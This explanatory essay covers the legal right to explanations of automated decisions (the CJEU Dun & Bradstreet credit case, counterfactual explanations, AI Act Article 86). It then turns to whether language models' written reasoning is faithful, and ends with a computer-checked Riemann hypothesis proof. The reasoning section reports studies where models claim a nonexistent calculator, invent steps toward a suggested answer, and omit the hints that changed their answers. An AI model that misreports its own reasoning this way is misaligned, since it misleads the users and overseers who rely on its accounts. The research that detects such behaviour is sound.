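An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer whom the Court calls CK. It said she was not creditworthy enough, based on an automated assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed.

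The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, later wrote that the company had disclosed little about CK's data or its own method, but had stated that its rating showed her to be especially creditworthy. The operator had used the same rating as its reason to refuse her. The court considered it highly likely that the company's information was false.

The operator might instead have misread a good rating or applied a strict rule of its own. But the contradiction at least gave CK and the court reason to be suspicious. If the company had falsely told her that a late payment had given her a poor rating, the explanation would have fitted the refusal, and perhaps nobody would have questioned it.

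In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had violated CK's right to information. It gave the company two weeks to provide meaningful information or properly justify withholding it. The company sent her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but in January 2020 the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She challenged that refusal before the Vienna court.

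### What the Vienna court thought she should receive

To enforce the ruling, the Vienna court had to specify what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert. He reported in February 2022 that the company would have to disclose the data it had processed and the part of its algorithm that had produced her rating, written as a simple formula. For each factor, it would also have to give the number of points she received, the range of values that earns those points, and the neighbouring ranges.

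Suppose the company gives 40 points to people aged 25 to 34 and 55 points to people aged 35 to 44. A 33-year-old who knows only that she got 40 points for age can check the company's addition. If she also knows the ranges, she can see that her score will rise by 15 points in two years.

The Vienna court also wanted CK to receive a list of other people's scores, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF. The list would cover scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. If it included the data behind each score, an expert could test whether the company had disclosed its real formula by applying that formula to the data. If the formula gave 420 points to someone who had received 510, it couldn't be the one the company used.

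Before deciding the case, the Vienna court referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice. It asked how much a company must disclose, and whether the information must be good enough for the person to contest the decision with some prospect of success. It also asked whether the person must be able to check that the information is true, which concerns the accuracy of the explanation. Other questions concerned trade secrets, other people's data, and an Austrian provision that usually denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret.

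### What the Court of Justice required

The Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. She must also be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision.

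| What the Court held | What it means for the explanation |
|---|---|
| The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. | The explanation must be accurate. |
| The description must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. | The explanation must be meaningful to the person who asked for it. |
| A complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough. | An explanation can be completely accurate and still fail because the person can't follow it. |
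| The company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. | A short statement can be both accurate and meaningful, provided the system really would have returned the other result. |
| If the company claims that information is secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing rights. | Someone outside the company sees the material needed to check the explanation. |

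The words "actually applied" rule out the toy lender's letter about the late payment. US lenders must also name the real factors in a refusal notice, but they don't have to explain them. The European company must explain them in a way the applicant can understand.

Although the Court rejected formulas, a company may still send one along with a plain explanation. The law firm Bird & Bird's commentary, *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, quotes the Court as saying that companies should find simple ways to convey the reasons or criteria behind a decision, and need not always disclose the full algorithm.

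This suits a customer who wants to understand the decision, but she has to trust that the simple explanation is true. The expert's formula would have been harder for CK to read, but another expert could have used it to catch a false explanation. The procedure for trade secrets might solve part of this problem, since an authority that receives the real calculation can compare it with what the company told the customer. However, the Court asks the authority to decide how much the customer may see, not to check whether the explanation is true.

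The Court also held that the Austrian provision on trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a company has a secret to protect.

### What the Court left undecided

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute, so the Court of Justice did not specify what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK. It also didn't say how closely a simplified explanation has to match the model. A company that uses SHAP or LIME to explain a neural network therefore can't tell from the judgment how large an error would make its explanation unlawful.

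CK's case also involved two companies. In an earlier case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court had held that a scoring company can itself make an automated decision by producing a score, which is why Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation. But an explanation of the score may not explain the refusal. Suppose the agency scored her 80 out of 100 and the operator required 85. The agency could truthfully explain why she got 80 and call it a good score, and she would still not know that the operator required 85.

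Like the US rule on notices, the judgment doesn't require predictions to be correct, and nobody found out whether CK would have paid the €10 a month.

### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion that companies describe the effect of different data resembles a proposal that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted companies to give people statements such as "if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". They argued that such statements could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that a company could provide them without explaining how its model works internally.

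One refusal has many possible counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues search for the one closest to the person's real data. They solve

arg min_x′ max_λ [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

x is the person's data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The second, d, is the distance between x and x′. Increasing λ gives the first term more weight, until the search finds an x′ whose output is close enough to y′ with as little change to her data as possible.

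The distance needs a common scale, because a year and a euro are not comparable. One solution that Wachter and colleagues use is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, this divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to favour explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

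Suppose a phone company starts every customer at 370 points, adds 10 for each year at her current address and subtracts 25 for each unpaid bill. It accepts anyone with at least 400 points. A customer with 3 years at her address and 2 unpaid bills has 370 + 30 − 50 = 350 points, so the company refuses her. The median absolute deviation is 5 years for time at an address and 1 for unpaid bills.

| Change that would give her 400 points | Distance |
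|---|---|
| 5 more years at her address | 5/5 = 1 |
| 2.5 more years and 1 bill fewer | 2.5/5 + 1/1 = 1.5 |
| 2 bills fewer | 2/1 = 2 |

The method's explanation would be that she would have passed with 8 years at her address. That is true, but waiting would take five years, and she could probably pay two bills this week. The method ignores this difference because its distance measures how unusual a change is, not how hard it would be for her to make. If the company skipped the division and added years to bills, the distances would be 5, 3.5 and 2, and the method would select paying the bills instead.

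### What a counterfactual can hide

All three statements in the table are faithful, and anyone with access to the system can confirm them by entering the altered data. But the company can choose which true statement to send. If it mentions only the bills, the customer won't learn that her address also affected the decision.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals. This helps when there are only three to choose from, but a model with 20 factors may allow thousands, and somebody still has to select a few.

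Counterfactuals also reveal little about how a system works. "You would have passed with no unpaid bills" is true under the phone company's formula, but it would also be true under a rule that refuses everyone with an unpaid bill and ignores addresses. The difference matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the company penalises people who have recently moved to the country. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, since they designed the method to avoid describing a model's internal logic. It seems acceptable for a customer who wants a phone, but a regulator needs the formula or the records.

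A counterfactual describes what the model would have done on the day of the decision. The company may have changed the model by the time she has paid her bills, so paying them does not guarantee her a contract.

A counterfactual could have helped CK in a different way, by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to name a change in her data that would have turned the refusal into an acceptance. That would have been difficult while the company maintained that her creditworthiness was already especially high. If no change in her data would have helped, she would have known to ask the operator about its own rules.

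### Applying the judgment in Austria

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded within two weeks. It wrote to the industry association for credit agencies that it would apply the judgment immediately and that companies must meet a high standard. A general description of how scoring works will probably not be enough, because the explanation must address the individual's case. Companies that claim a trade secret may have to show it to the authority, and those that fail to provide the required information risk a fine.

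The Datenschutzbehörde said that, under the judgment, the right to this kind of explanation applies at least to automated decisions under Article 22. This leaves it unclear whether the right also applies when a person plays a real part in the decision.

Magenta, an Austrian mobile company, describes its credit check in the notice *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung* (2026). The company sends a customer's details to CRIF, a credit agency, which returns several scores and a recommendation. One score, from 0 to 100, depends only on payment history, such as unpaid debts and insolvencies. Another, from 250 to 700 for private contracts, also uses age, gender, name and address. Income and wealth don't count. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the customer will fail to pay.

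The notice is fairly informative. A customer learns that moving house could change her score because people in some areas default more often, so the toy lender's postcode rule is realistic. She also learns that her score can change even if her data stay the same, because CRIF's general statistics affect it. Finally, she learns that someone with a low score may still get a contract that doesn't include a phone paid for in advance, since Magenta uses different thresholds for the two kinds of contract. This is close to a counterfactual, but it changes what she asks for rather than her data.

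But she can't tell whether her own address raised or lowered her score, or by how much. The notice says that the exact calculation is CRIF's trade secret. The judgment doesn't necessarily require CRIF to publish it, but a customer who asked about her own refusal and received only this notice would have a good case for a fuller explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The right covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The person affected can use it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

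She can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education and law enforcement, and the German security company usd notes that it also includes creditworthiness assessments.

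Article 86 differs from the GDPR mainly in that it can apply when a human made the decision. At Magenta, for example, some applications go to staff, who ask for more documents and check the case. A refused customer might struggle to show that such a decision was solely automated, but Article 86 could still apply if the staff relied on a high-risk system's output. For decisions the GDPR already covers, Article 86 adds little, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right.

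Article 86 also doesn't contain the words "actually applied". A bank could give a clear but false account of a system's role, and the customer would have to argue that a false explanation can't be meaningful. CDBF thinks the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment could influence how courts read Article 86. If it does, courts should require the explanation to be true as well as clear.

### When the right applies

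The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The new regulation doesn't amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article kept the Act's general starting date. That date is still 2 August 2026 in Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

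It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

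Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. A literal reading would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it used an unchanged scoring system from 2026. The amending regulation explains this exemption mainly as a way to spare companies new technical requirements and certificates, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030 for their systems.

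For now, someone in CK's position has a safer claim under the GDPR. That could change too, since usd reports that the EU is still negotiating GDPR amendments and expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

### A separate duty to be accurate

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 15 of the GDPR, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of decision accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their use. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for the organisations that use it. Article 13 of the Act requires the system to be transparent enough for those organisations to interpret its output and use it properly.

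Both articles are in the part of the Act postponed until December 2027. Until then, a refused borrower may therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of a decision made using a system that does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement.

Even after that date, the two kinds of information will go to different people. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its scoring system flags 80% of the borrowers who would default, but also 30% of those who would repay. The bank needs these figures to decide how far to rely on a refusal. A refused applicant could also use the 30% figure as a reason to ask for a human review, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to give it to her.

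## A language model's account of how it reached its answer

A refused borrower has to get an explanation from her bank, but a chatbot user can ask the chatbot itself how it reached its answer. Chatbots run on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model can also write out its working before it answers. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones.

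A language model can write out its working before it answers or explain the answer afterwards. The same network produces both accounts and the answer, so either account can be unfaithful. An explanation given afterwards can only describe a computation that has already finished, but earlier working can change the answer because the model processes everything it has written so far before it produces the next token.

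### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the company, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

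The network had instead estimated the size of the total and, at the same time, worked out the last digit separately. For the size, a part of the network that responds to adding something near 57 activated a part that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a total near 92. For the last digit, the network detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it had memorised that such numbers add up to one ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

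The model's explanation is partly right, because the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But Lindsey and colleagues found no carried 1 in the computation they traced. The schoolbook steps still fully justify the answer, since anyone who follows them can see that the total must be 95.

The false explanation matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could also get 105 if its estimate was above 100, an error that nobody who believed its explanation would expect.

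Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted its weights until it added correctly, whatever method it used. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. The shoppers who defended a jam they had not chosen also gave reasons that sounded plausible.

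### How the tracing works

A neuron in a language model is a unit that takes in many numbers and returns one. Neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore describe a way to study a more readable stand-in for the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
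2. They labelled features by looking at the text that activated them. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.
3. For one question, they calculated how much each active feature affected later features and the answer.
4. They discarded the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings, which left a diagram of the route from question to answer.

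Like LIME, this method explains an inexact stand-in for the model. Wherever the stand-in's numbers differ from the model's, a correction makes up the difference. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size indicates how much the diagram leaves unexplained. The stand-in also copies the model's attention, which moves information between words, without explaining why the model attended to particular words.

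The researchers therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The diagram showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer Sacramento. Swapping one state for another is a more informative test than deleting part of an X-ray, because researchers can use the diagram to predict the exact new answer.

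They also tested part of the addition route. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in many texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

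These tests are good evidence that the features in a diagram do what their labels indicate, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The model could in principle also carry a 1 in the part they can't see, though the route they found accounts for both digits without one.

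### True working and invented working

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the steps the model wrote before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root. This written step was faithful, because the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The trace showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

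The researchers then told the model that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the trace showed the model working backwards from 4. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model invented steps that led to those. In the square root problem, it reached the correct answer no matter what they suggested.

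If the angle is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, which is close to the invented 0.8. A reader who checked the answer on a calculator might have concluded that the model had calculated the cosine and rounded it.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked. The trace also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion in the cosine problem but not in the other one, because that depends on attention.

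### Hints that change the answer

Tracing takes a lot of work and often fails, so most research on written reasoning uses a simpler test. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and it should appear in the written reasoning if that reasoning is faithful.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models hints, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the hints. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of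 the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so reasoning that looks thorough may still be unfaithful. Anthropic also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 as a check against Anthropic's result. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for example by stating that a Stanford professor believed it, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them.

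The table shows six of the models. The last two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor".

| Model | Correct without a hint | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
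| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

More accurate models tended to acknowledge hints more often. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.76. There are clear exceptions, such as OLMo, which was less accurate than Qwen but acknowledged more hints. The number of weights a model used for each token made little difference.

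Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint. The hint may also be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hint, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began with a keyword search found one in 97.3%. Sonnet was instructed to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, since reasoning can mention the professor and then present the answer as an independent conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's score also rose, from 39% in Anthropic's study to 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.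 Comparisons between models in the same study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

Young's results cover only wrong hints, and models may write something different when a hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern is common, readers are least likely to find out that a model relied on a hint when its answer is correct.

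*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary yes-or-no questions, without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the answers is wrong, and something other than the stated facts about the rivers is probably producing the yes. Reasoning models did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

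### Tasks that require written reasoning

One reply to the hint experiments is that a model that has been given an answer doesn't need to work one out. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate results, the model has to rely partly on the written steps, so they should be a better guide to how it reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025.

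Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested part of this idea on questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in several written steps. They put a mistake in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, the written step had probably influenced the answer.

| Type of question | Correct without planted mistakes | Planted mistake led to a wrong answer |
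|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model usually still reached the right answer, without mentioning the mistake. For example, a "7" might replace the "2" in the problem, and the model would give the correct total anyway. The written reasoning mattered more on harder questions, as predicted in the reply.

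Some of this could instead be because the planted mistakes for the exam questions and puzzles included confident claims that a wrong answer was right, which are much like hints. On a hard question, a model may accept such a claim because it has no better answer, even if its own reasoning would not have decided the answer. Jia and Mu partly ruled this out by changing only numbers in difficult arithmetic problems. These changes led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for number changes in school mathematics.

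The low figure for school mathematics also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use its reasoning there. The original question and the earlier steps were still in its input, so it could have recalculated the altered step internally and relied on the other steps.

Jia and Mu claim only that the text constrains the answer, not that it describes what happens inside the network. Text can do the first without the second. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "36 + 59 = 95, carrying the 1" in the middle of a longer problem, the 95 would affect everything that followed, but the remark about carrying would still be false as a description of how the model added the numbers.

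The reply may also apply to fewer problems as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer model may therefore be able to solve a problem without the written reasoning that an older model needed, in which case the reasoning it writes need not match how it reached its answer.

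### How written reasoning can improve accuracy without explaining the answer

Models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning first, especially in mathematics. This makes it tempting to read the steps as an explanation of the success. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributed. They stopped a model after every step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. The importance of a step is the change in that proportion:

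A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is everything written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the final answer given s, and Q(s, a) is the chance given both s and a.

In one geometry problem, the model raised the possibility of an error in two steps that read much alike. In the first, it considered checking the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. In the second, it checked the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, so the step's importance was 0.42.

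Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points made up only 1.8% of the steps that one small model wrote for a set of mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, though, nearly every response contained at least one.

Du and colleagues also compared the same small model with its reasoning mode on and off. From the first step onwards, 24% of responses were likely to end in the correct answer with the mode off, compared with 61% with it on. They conclude that reasoning mode helps mainly because the model has in effect solved more problems before it starts writing.

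That conclusion seems too strong. Before she starts, someone good at long division is already almost certain to get the right answer, but she still needs to work it out on paper. The model also wrote out its reasoning every time it finished a problem, so a high chance of success at the start could mean that it reliably does the necessary reasoning in writing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would always have got it right. Their measure finds the steps that change the model's chance of success, which may not be the steps where it does most of its reasoning.

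It is more revealing when combined with a hint. Du and colleagues gave the model 100 stories from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Most readers thought they had, but the hint suggested they hadn't. The hint raised agreement with its verdict from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of responses in which at least one step of the model's argument noticeably affected the verdict, from 58% to 15%.

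*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. The program's predictions, made before the model had written any reasoning, were as accurate as those of another language model that read all of the reasoning.

Finally, Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could identify the important steps. They trained language models to do this and checked the 0.5% of steps that the better models ranked highest. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. This may be partly because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

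A right answer is a poor reason to believe a model's account of how it reached that answer. Du and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues' suggestion that written reasoning is best understood as a place to store partial results. If so, the reasoning could help the model without showing readers how the model used it, just as notes on scrap paper can help the person who writes them without showing anyone else how she used them.

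The reader can still check the working as an argument. If every step of a calculation is valid, the result is correct, whether or not the model got there that way. The reader can check 36 + 59 this way but not the cosine, because the only step the model gave was using a calculator that didn't exist.

### Whether single neurons have one meaning

The researchers who did the 2025 tracing used a stand-in for the original network because they thought its neurons were too hard to interpret. A well-known example of such a neuron, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If neurons could be interpreted after all, researchers could trace the original network without worrying about how well a stand-in matched it.

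Several groups argued in 2026 that this is possible. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as a common kind of learned feature, meaning that a similarly small number matter at once. They then built a method that traces neurons directly.

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that had persuaded much of the field to accept it. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer, but after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if a neuron's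 positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His colleagues published the technical evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in part of a language model, a standard measure of the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

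That result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons than the smallest that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, a complete explanation of one token would be too long for anyone to follow, like the regression with thousands of variables.

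Anthropic research, also from November, shows that whether a neuron has one meaning depends on how its meaning is defined. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by its effect, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

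They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. An explanation of why a model names a certain author would therefore be long but made of readable parts.

These results make tracing look more promising than it did in 2025, at least for models whose internals outsiders can inspect. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. Readable neurons also wouldn't explain attention, which was the missing part in the cosine example.

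Another approach is to have software describe the computation in words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for each token of a model's written reasoning, and uses the descriptions to train a program that detects where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The descriptions could help researchers find suspicious passages faster than by tracing each one by hand. But they are also explanations, so someone has to check them against the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with theirs by replacing Texas with California.

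A complete account of a network's parts is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety sooner, including identifying which factors led a model to a particular decision. That can take much less than a full diagram of the network. For example, the researchers showed that the suggested answer determined the invented cosine just by suggesting a different answer.

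## A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anyone can check that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how a language model added the numbers. In November 2026, mathematicians similarly checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician and an AI system had found the proof together. Computers confirmed within about a day that it was correct, but hardly anyone understands it yet.

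### What the hypothesis says

A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many prime numbers there are up to x. For one million it gives about 78,628. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

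Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Lowell Schoenfeld had worked out a precise version in 1976. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

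|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x. For one million the limit is about 550. A computer can count that far directly, but the formula also covers numbers far too large for any computer to reach.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note about the discovery. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

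The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument depends on counting repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at each point of interest, there can be at most 10 such points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but it is hard to say what differentiating a whole number would mean.

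Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy problem and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led the pair to try a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link imitated one repeat. Claude suggested that for a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

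On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of computer code, about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain it. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge first said that a written version had more than 250,000 unreadable pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Their more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

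### What a proof checker establishes

The code is in Lean, which Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean requires every step of a proof to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. One such rule allows anyone who has "A" and "if A then B" to write down "B":

1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. Therefore 12 is even.

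A checker compares line 3 with the rule and accepts the line. It would reject "therefore 12 is a square" because the rule doesn't produce that line. It doesn't use the meaning of "even", and it works the same way whether the proof has three lines or 17 million.

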